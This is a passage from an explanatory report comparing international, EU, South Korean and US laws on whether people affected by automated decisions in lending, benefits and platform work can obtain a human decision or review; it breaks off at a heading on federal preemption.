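The lender's position also depends on what the state chooses. The Framework Convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a state may either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The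 EU's ratification therefore probably gives a borrower in Finland little that EU law did not already provide.

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect at least three months after that requirement is met, so even if enough members had ratified it in November, it could not have been in force by December.

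### What the ILO agreed for platform workers

Long before the ILO had a treaty on automated decisions, its 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data recommended that decisions about a worker "should not be based solely on the automated processing" of that worker's data. The code has no exceptions to this and is not binding.

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, on people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention covers the self-employed as well as employees, which matters because most platforms insist that their workers are self-employed.

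The ILO adopted its convention on platform workers by 406 votes to 8. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a note from the American law firm Littler, reports that the United States was among eight countries voting against. There may have been fewer than eight, because each country's government has two votes at the ILO, while its employers and workers have one each and need not vote with the government.

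Article 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers automated decisions. It requires states to ensure that workers can get a written explanation from a platform, on request and "without unreasonable delay", of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. Workers must also be able to get a review on the same terms, but for a shorter list of decisions.

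| What the platform's software does | Written explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Sends her fewer trips | Yes, if the drop is significant | No |
| Cuts the fare for future trips | Probably, if the cut is significant | No |
| Withholds money she has already earned | Probably, if the amount is significant | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Suspends or deactivates her account | Yes | Yes, "as appropriate" |

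The article's second paragraph requires platforms to "have appropriate human involvement" in giving effect to these entitlements, but the article does not expressly require a human to carry out the review. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this must mean meaningful human review, by someone able to consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the result. If the platform ran the same program on the same data again, the driver would presumably get the same answer.

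De Stefano is a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and discloses this, so the reading is partly an advocate's. It has some support in the text, because the human involvement has to serve the explanation and the review. A platform could not satisfy the article by pointing to engineers who monitor its dispatch software. But the word "appropriate" leaves room for a weaker reading, since a government could accept a platform that lets a program handle the reviews and has an employee check one in fifty.

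The drafting history will not help much in interpreting Article 15. According to De Stefano, the spokespersons for employers and workers settled the article in private, and governments had little chance to record their own understanding of it. The negotiators could have written "human review" if they had agreed on it, so the vaguer phrase looks like a compromise that each side can describe to its members as a success.

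The article is broader than data protection law in one respect. It applies to decisions "generated by an automated decision-making system", without the GDPR's requirement that they be based "solely" on automated processing. If an Uber manager clicked "approve" on every suspension the software proposed, the company could argue under the GDPR that a human had decided. That argument would be harder to make under the article, because the system would still have generated the decision.

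Under Article 13, a platform must tell workers before engaging them that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions, and how far those systems affect their working conditions. But Article 24 requires states to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", and a platform could cite this requirement to keep its explanations short. States that face substantial problems may also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions. The campaign group Privacy International complained in *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* that the draft did not deal adequately with automated systems, and it still sees gaps in the adopted text.

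The Convention is weaker than the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to make the initial decision to suspend a worker. Under the Convention, a program could suspend a driver on Friday evening, and she could request a review but lose a weekend's earnings while she waited. European workers lose nothing, because the ILO's constitution prevents its conventions from reducing protections already in national law. The Convention would matter more in countries with no rule on automated suspensions.

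No driver can rely on the Convention yet. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026), a record kept by an EU agency, confirms that the Convention does not bind a country until that country ratifies it. It enters into force twelve months after two states have ratified, so the earliest possible date was June 2027, even if two had ratified immediately.

### Principles without a legal duty

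Governments have been quicker to agree on texts that do not bind them. The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, with the support of all 193 member states at the time. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265 on AI in March 2024 and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology, that September.

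| Text | Operative words | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | "capacity for human determination" | A design aim for those who build and run AI |
| OECD AI Principles, 2024 | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | The same |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | A staff member "able to review and correct the decision" | An option that individuals should have |
| General Assembly Resolution 78/265, 2024 | "human decision-making alternatives" | Encouragement to states |
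| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | "robust human oversight" | A pledge by states |

UNESCO's wording is the most useful to an individual. It recommends that people be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and then make submissions to a named member of staff at the company or public body, who must have the power to change the result. UNESCO did not limit this human review on request to solely automated decisions, so the Moldovan claimant could explain her sister's wages to an official who could restore the benefit, even if another official had signed the original letter. The Recommendation also calls for "final human determination" where a decision may be a matter of life and death or hard to reverse.

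But all of these sentences use "should". The claimant could cite the Recommendation in a case under Moldovan law, but a judge could ignore it.

The OECD's principles recommend that "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people that develop or operate AI systems, build in a capacity for human "determination" in the earlier version and "oversight" in the later one. They do not specify who may demand that this capacity be used. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas "oversight" suggests that a person monitors a system that makes it. This shift may be unintentional, since the newer phrase had become standard by 2024. Both versions separately recommend giving people harmed by an AI system's output enough information to challenge it, but neither requires that a human hear the challenge.

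The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, which the United States led, without a vote. Its phrase "human decision-making alternatives" resembles the language of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from the same administration. The resolution lists these alternatives only "where appropriate and relevant", and as one of three examples joined by "or". The other two are review of automated decisions and effective redress for people harmed by them. A government could therefore fairly say it had followed the resolution if it offered compensation without ever offering a human decision-maker.

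The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on human rights, has concentrated on harm and transparency. Since 2017 it has expressed concern in its privacy resolutions that automated profiling may lead to discrimination. In a July 2023 resolution on new technologies, it asked for decisions supported by AI to be adequately explainable. An explanation would help the claimant discover the error about her sister's wages, but it would not help her find an official to correct it.

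Soft law often supplies the wording for later statutes, and the EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention already draw on the OECD's definition of an AI system. Soft-law provisions on human control have been less influential. No treaty has yet adopted UNESCO's idea of a named employee with the power to correct the decision.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, had reported the general plan in September. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

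- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

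Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

The Compact's first guardrail addresses a different problem from the one in the Moldovan welfare office. In the terms used for the other texts, it is a form of human oversight, because it concerns whether somebody, presumably a developer, operator or government, can intervene in a system. A bank could let a program refuse every loan application and still respect all four guardrails, as long as its staff could tell when the program malfunctioned and switch it off. An applicant with a grievance would have no right to speak to those staff.

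Nobody has agreed a text, and the British government has published only the guardrails. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law at home. For now, then, there is no British bill that sets out how the guardrails would work in practice.

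Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Even if Burnham succeeds, a declaration by G20 leaders would be a political commitment, because the G20 cannot make law. A binding agreement would need a separate treaty, which would have to wait for ratifications, as the delayed treaties before it have.

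In June 2019, G20 leaders, including those of China, Russia and the United States, welcomed non-binding AI principles that took their wording from the first version of the OECD's principles. The G20 principles therefore include the "capacity for human determination", which is closer to a human decision than anything in Burnham's four guardrails.

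## Do AI laws that require human oversight give people a right to a human?

AI laws that require human oversight generally do not give people a right to a human decision. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both require people to oversee certain AI systems, but neither entitles a person who was refused a loan to have a human decide the application. The AI Act gives that person at most a right to an explanation. The EU's Platform Work Directive, however, requires a human to make some decisions about people who work through apps.

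### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and *deployers*, who use them. Most of these duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these systems are lifts, medical devices or other products regulated by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or safety components of such products. Annex III lists the rest by use, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

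Suppose a Finnish lender installs a credit-scoring system that first went on sale in 2028, and the system turns down the applicant from 2015 again.

Article 14 concerns the company that built the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stop it. They must also be able to guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to override the output "in any particular situation". The article does not require them to use these abilities on the applicant's case, so the company could comply fully even if nobody at the lender ever overrode a refusal.

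Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. So somebody at the lender should be able to reverse the refusal. But the article does not require that person to open the applicant's file, or the lender to put the applicant in touch with them. The lender is free to organise its own staff, and one overseer might be responsible for 100,000 applications a year.

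Article 26 requires the lender to tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system on him, even if the system only helps an employee decide. The lender must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. The logs might show whether anybody intervened, but the article does not entitle the applicant to see them.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that he can invoke himself. The Commission's first draft of the Act contained no individual rights or remedies, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out, and legislators added this one later. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the conditions:

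- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one used for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them similarly significantly.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition is easy to meet because it depends on what the applicant believes. He could then demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and might learn that his mother tongue had counted against him. But Article 86 requires only this explanation. The lender does not have to listen to his reply or reconsider the loan.

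Article 85 also allows anyone, including the applicant, to complain to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its monitoring work. If it found that the lender had no competent overseer, it could fine the lender, but this would not get the applicant his loan. Article 86 may be harder to enforce, because the Act lists fines for deployers that breach Article 26 but leaves penalties for breaching Article 86 to national law. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) also finds Article 86 structurally weak on enforceability and accountability.

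### Two stricter rules on biometric identification

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rules on systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Under Article 14(5), if a football club's cameras match a man at the gate to its list of banned supporters, the club may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The man does not have to ask for this. But the two people only have to check that he is the person on the list, and a program could still decide whether to turn him away. EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

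Article 26(10) covers police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely on the output" of the identification system. Unlike the similar ban in the EU's police data directive, this one does not let member states make exceptions by law. But it refers only to the output of that one system, so police might argue that they had complied if they combined the match with a phone location record that another program had found.

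### What the July 2026 amendment postponed

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

| Provision | Applies from | What the refused applicant can demand under it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No human decision; the lender must tell him it uses the system |
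| Articles 14 and 26, for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Not relevant to a loan |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but see below | An explanation |

The amendment postponed Articles 6 to 27 of the Act (Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III), except for one paragraph about guidelines. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time.

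Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date did not change. In principle, people have been able to demand explanations under it since August. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for Austria's social ministry, already advises companies on how to answer these demands.

A lender has two good arguments for refusing. One is that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, does not apply until then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86.

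The other argument, based on Article 111(2), is harder to answer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended paragraph, which covers high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin in December 2027. The whole regulation applies to the companies that sell or use these systems "only if" the design changes significantly from that date. Every scoring system in use today went on the market before then. Read literally, the paragraph therefore excludes all of them from Article 86 for now, and permanently excludes those whose design never changes significantly.

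A court might resist that reading because Article 86 would then have no effect for its first 16 months. Still, anyone who wants an explanation this winter would do better to request it under the GDPR.

The same paragraph will weaken the oversight duties after 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, if a developer has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. A bank could buy such a system in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

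### When the AI Act and the GDPR both apply

The AI Act applies alongside data protection law, so a lender still needs an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR before it lets the system refuse people without human involvement. How much each law gives the applicant depends on how the lender makes the decision. The table assumes that the AI Act's postponed duties have begun and that the system is new enough to be covered.

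| How the company decides | AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk AI system refuses a loan and nobody looks | Oversight and notice; an explanation if other EU law does not provide one | Forbidden without an exception; human intervention on request if the exception is contract or consent |
| An employee weighs the AI system's score with other facts and refuses | Oversight, notice and probably an explanation | Usually nothing |
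| A simple points table, which is probably not AI, refuses a loan automatically | Nothing | The same as in the first row |
| An AI system refuses car insurance automatically | Nothing, because Annex III covers only life and health insurance | The same as in the first row |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The Court of Justice has found a right to an explanation of automated decisions in the GDPR, so Article 86 will matter mainly in cases like the one in the second row, where an employee took part in the decision.

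It is unclear how many such cases Article 86 covers. The article requires a decision "on the basis of" the system's output, but recital 171, printed beneath it in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes a decision "based mainly upon" that output. If courts follow the recital, Article 86 may cover few decisions that the GDPR does not already cover. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score that a lender "draws strongly" on can be an automated decision under the GDPR, and few decisions would rest mainly on a score without drawing strongly on it.

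Together, the two laws could help the applicant more than either would alone. He might learn from the lender's explanation that the employee who signed his refusal had seen only the score. He could then argue that the decision was solely automated and ask for human intervention under the GDPR. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the lender to have somebody with the training and authority to overrule the system. That person would be an obvious choice to review his case, although the lender could choose someone else.

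### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty began almost two years ahead of the EU's. It covers *high-impact* AI, which includes systems for screening loan and job applicants. Under Article 34, businesses that offer such systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them, prepare a way to explain the systems' results, protect users and keep records of these measures.

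Article 34 of South Korea's AI law does not give a borrower who is refused a loan the right to a human decision. The science ministry can investigate businesses and order them to correct a breach. If a business ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Act distinguishes the *user* of an AI product from the *affected person*, someone like the borrower whose life, safety or basic rights the product significantly affects. Article 3 provides that affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But the article sets out general principles and includes no procedure for requesting an explanation, so Article 86 of the AI Act is the firmer right on paper.

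It is also unclear whether the bank has any duties under the Act, which regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to provide AI products and services. A bank that bought a screening tool for its own loan department could argue that it is only the tool's user. In that case, only the seller, with whom the borrower has no dealings, would have to arrange supervision. As in Europe, the borrower would do better to rely on data protection law, which in South Korea has its own rule on fully automated decisions.

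### Decisions that only a human may take

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, contains both an oversight duty and individual rights. If a delivery app concludes from a courier's location data that she has been faking deliveries, it may flag her, but under Article 10 a human being must make any decision to suspend her, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The platform cannot avoid this requirement by citing her contract or her consent, as it might try to do under the GDPR.

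Having a human decide before a suspension takes effect matters because software can suspend many people wrongly. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (cited in Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

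If a manager does suspend the courier on the software's advice, Article 11 requires the platform to give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If a review finds that the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or compensate her if it can't. These rights cover decisions that automated systems "supported" as well as those they took, so the platform cannot avoid them by showing that a person was involved. They apply to self-employed couriers as well as employees.

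The directive also does more than the AI Act to make oversight work. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and must regularly evaluate how those systems affect workers. Overseers may override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act gives no such protection to, for example, a bank employee who often overrules an AI system.

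The human-decision rule covers pay and the allocation of work only when the result is as damaging as a suspension. Otherwise, a platform may let software set the fare for a delivery or assign it to a courier. The courier can ask for an explanation and a review.

### Four countries met the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had written the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

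*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the regional governments, had already urged the federal government to present a bill. The European Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting EU rules on whistleblowers late. A new law may not be an improvement in every respect. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

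The delay directly harms workers, because a person normally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law. If the same app suspended a courier in Berlin this week, she could not use Article 10 to insist on a human decision. A German court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where it could, and she might sue the state for losses caused by its delay. Her more practical option would be Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule behind the Uber fine.

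## What have governments in the United States proposed and enacted?

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. The White House proposed one in 2022 without giving it legal force, and only an instruction to government agencies remains at federal level. California and Colorado have passed rules that bind private companies, which do not start to apply until 2027.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Access to a human |
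|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Never binding; archived | Opt-out, and review on request |
| Federal agency memo, March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 | Opt-out, and review on request |
| Federal agency memo, April 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | Review on request |
| California privacy rules, 2025 | Binding; duties on automated decisions start 1 January 2027 | Opt-out or appeal, as the business chooses |
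| California SB 947, 2026 | Enacted; starts 1 July 2027 | A human check before discipline or dismissal |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | Appeal, with human review if feasible |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | Enacted; due to start 1 January 2027 | Human review |

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles, the last of which is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate" and should have access to "a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems you encounter".

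The principle applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, even if an employee makes the final decision. For the riskiest decisions, such as criminal sentencing and medical care, a human should consider the case before the system can act, even if nobody asks.

In its longer explanation of the principle, the White House described a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her records with her dog's. She tracked down the mistake, but her doctors were afraid to override the system. The White House therefore asked organisations to provide a person to talk to and, if a reviewer overrules the system, to enter the new decision everywhere the old one went and undo the consequences. Few binding laws go into that much detail.

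The opt-out's weak point is the phrase "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the circumstances. Someone applying for unemployment benefits may well expect to reach an official by phone. But if every benefits office replaced its phone line with an app, people would eventually stop expecting that, and the case for an opt-out would weaken.

None of this created a legal right. According to a disclaimer on its second page, the document is non-binding, is not US government policy and gives nobody a claim against the government or anyone else. The Biden White House's website, including its page on human alternatives, is now an archive marked "frozen in time".

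### What federal agencies must do

The Blueprint influenced binding rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages the federal government's internal operations, to set minimum practices for agencies' use of AI. His order told OMB to draw on the Blueprint for these practices, including human consideration of adverse decisions. OMB issued the resulting memo in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

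Friedler and Selbst trace the wording from one document to the next in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has some interest in showing its influence, but the borrowing is easy to see, since both the Blueprint and the 2024 memo call for a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to appeal or contest a result.

The table compares OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with the memo OMB issued to replace it.

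| | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | No such requirement |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, but not for fraud, cybersecurity or criminal investigations | Only in pilot programmes, "when possible" |
| Human review | "Timely human consideration", where practicable | "Timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
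| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not take without extra human oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |

Suppose a woman asks a federal agency for a loan to repair her house after a flood. An AI system detects an intact roof in aerial photographs and recommends a refusal, although the water has ruined her ground floor. Under the 2024 memo she could probably have asked for a human assessor from the start, and the agency would have had to tell her that AI led to the refusal. Under the 2025 memo she can still get a person to review the refusal, but she may not know that she needs to send photographs of the damage inside.

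The 2025 memo keeps the review requirement almost unchanged, with, if anything, fewer qualifications. Both memos cover more decisions than European data protection law does, because the system's output needs to be only a "principal basis" for the decision. They would still cover the woman's refusal if an official had signed it.

Friedler and Selbst interpret the loss of notice and opt-outs as a move away from individual rights and towards managing risk. That seems right for those two requirements, but the review requirement fits less well, since individuals request appeals. It may be that review was kept because it adds little work for agencies. Many already hear appeals, and the memo lets them use the same process for decisions made with AI.

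An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Intelligence agencies do not have to follow it. Because the memo is an instruction from one part of the government to another, the woman could not normally sue the agency for ignoring it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, met the deadline. Others reclassified their systems or had work left to do, and a few seem to have missed the deadline entirely. The Departments of Justice and of Health and Human Services were among the agencies that neither answered FedScoop's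 questions nor published updated lists of their systems. Agencies had rarely used waivers by then.

### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator wrote rules on automated decision-making technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 23 September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

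The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making about lending, housing, education, work or health care. They do not apply if a person is involved to the degree the rules define as sufficient. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the regulator dropped that provision in 2025.

Suppose a delivery company in Los Angeles uses software to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspects of fraud. The company must tell drivers about the software before using it, and must normally let them opt out. If a driver opts out, the company can't leave the decision about his account to the software. A manager can still look at the software's fraud score, as long as she really makes the decision herself.

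But the company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets drivers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision and must consider information they send. Most companies will probably prefer appeals, because any driver might opt out but only those who have lost their accounts have a reason to appeal. Many Californians will therefore get human review on request instead of an opt-out, and drivers will be without work while they wait for it.

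A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses software to decide whom to hire or admit to a course, if it uses the software only to assess how well people would perform. The software must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers assigning work and setting pay. A job applicant whom a program rejects in error may therefore have no way to reach a human under these rules, even though the rules cover work.

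Borrowers may have even less protection. Lending is on the list of significant decisions, but the Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. That includes most of what people submit when they apply for a personal loan, so the Finnish applicant from 2015 would probably get no opt-out or appeal in California. He could still demand the reasons for his refusal under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

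The Consumer Privacy Act protects California residents, including employees, job applicants and contractors. It binds only for-profit businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million or a substantial trade in personal data. The rules therefore do not cover state benefits offices or most charities and small landlords. The privacy regulator and the state attorney general can enforce the rules, but the Act lets individuals sue only over data breaches.

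### California's law on firing by software

California's second measure, SB 947, is a form of prohibition. It follows a broader bill on the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. HR Dive reports that Newsom shared the concern of the bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most innocuous tools. McNerney returned with the narrower SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026. His office describes it as the first law of its kind in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

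The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and has two main rules:

- An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

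The second rule targets rubber-stamping, which a ban on "solely" automated decisions would not prevent by itself. It requires some work from the manager who signs the dismissal, but it is unclear how much.

A warehouse's software might recommend firing a packer for scanning too few parcels last month, when in fact her scanner was faulty and the log missed a third of her work. The statute lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with personnel files, witness interviews or the packer's own work, any of which might reveal the fault. But it also lets the reviewer use the "data that was collected or used to produce" the output. A manager could therefore open the same scanner log, see the same low number and confirm the dismissal. That review would catch a mistake in the software's addition, but not the missing scans.

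When the employer dismisses the packer, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a person she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her own data that the system used. The contact person only has to give her information. Although the statute requires a human to corroborate the output before the decision, it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision once she explains about the scanner.

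Legislators removed several stronger provisions along the way:

| Earlier versions | Final statute |
|---|---|
| Workers | Employees |
| Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| A copy of the last 12 months of the worker's data | A description of the data |
| Workers could sue for damages | Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it |

The first two changes matter most to people who work through apps. A 2020 ballot measure lets ride-hailing and delivery companies treat their drivers as contractors, so SB 947 probably doesn't protect the deactivated driver in Los Angeles, who must rely on the privacy rules instead. The word "deactivation" remains in one clause about evidence. This looks like an oversight, though a driver's lawyer might try to rely on it.

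That clause otherwise helps employees. Once somebody shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the statute does not define "primarily", and only the employer knows how its managers reached their decision. An employer with no record of what the reviewer looked at would have a weak case.

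The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is unlikely to deter a large company from unlawfully dismissing one person. The Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, and a court can award punitive damages and legal fees. The law covers state and local government as well as private employers. It does not apply where a union agreement clearly waives it and otherwise protects employees from algorithmic management, or where federal aviation or defence work requires the system.

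SB 947 and the privacy rules can apply to the same employer. The privacy rules may entitle the packer to an opt-out or an appeal if her manager does a poor job of corroborating the decision. If the manager corroborates it thoroughly, the software has arguably not replaced human decision-making, so the privacy rules no longer entitle her to either.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. Its AI Act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company that decided against somebody would have had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". It would not have had to offer an appeal if that was not in the person's interest, for instance because delay could endanger a life.

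This right would have been firmer than either of California's. It covered borrowers and job applicants, applied even when an employee had used the software's advice, and did not let companies choose between an opt-out and an appeal. But nobody ever used it, because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. Legislators had postponed it from February to June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that it drew significant industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

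Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new law drops many of the old one's procedures, including impact assessments. The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than AI as such. Scace says the old law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one concentrates on matters such as notice. The new law keeps human review, which Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists as one of its four main concerns, along with transparency, notice and recordkeeping.

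The law applies to consequential decisions that the technology "materially influences", a phrase quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Suppose a company's software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. The software has surely influenced the outcome for the applicant in 150th place, whose application nobody read. Its influence is less clear for the applicant in 15th place, whom the manager interviewed and rejected. California's privacy rules would probably not cover the applicant in 15th place, because a human made the decision.

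The attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the rules will cover the law's disclosure requirements. Those requirements will affect human review too, since a rejected applicant is unlikely to ask for a review if the letter does not make clear that software ranked him. Companies will have little time to adjust if the final rules arrive near the deadline.

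### Federal attempts to override the states

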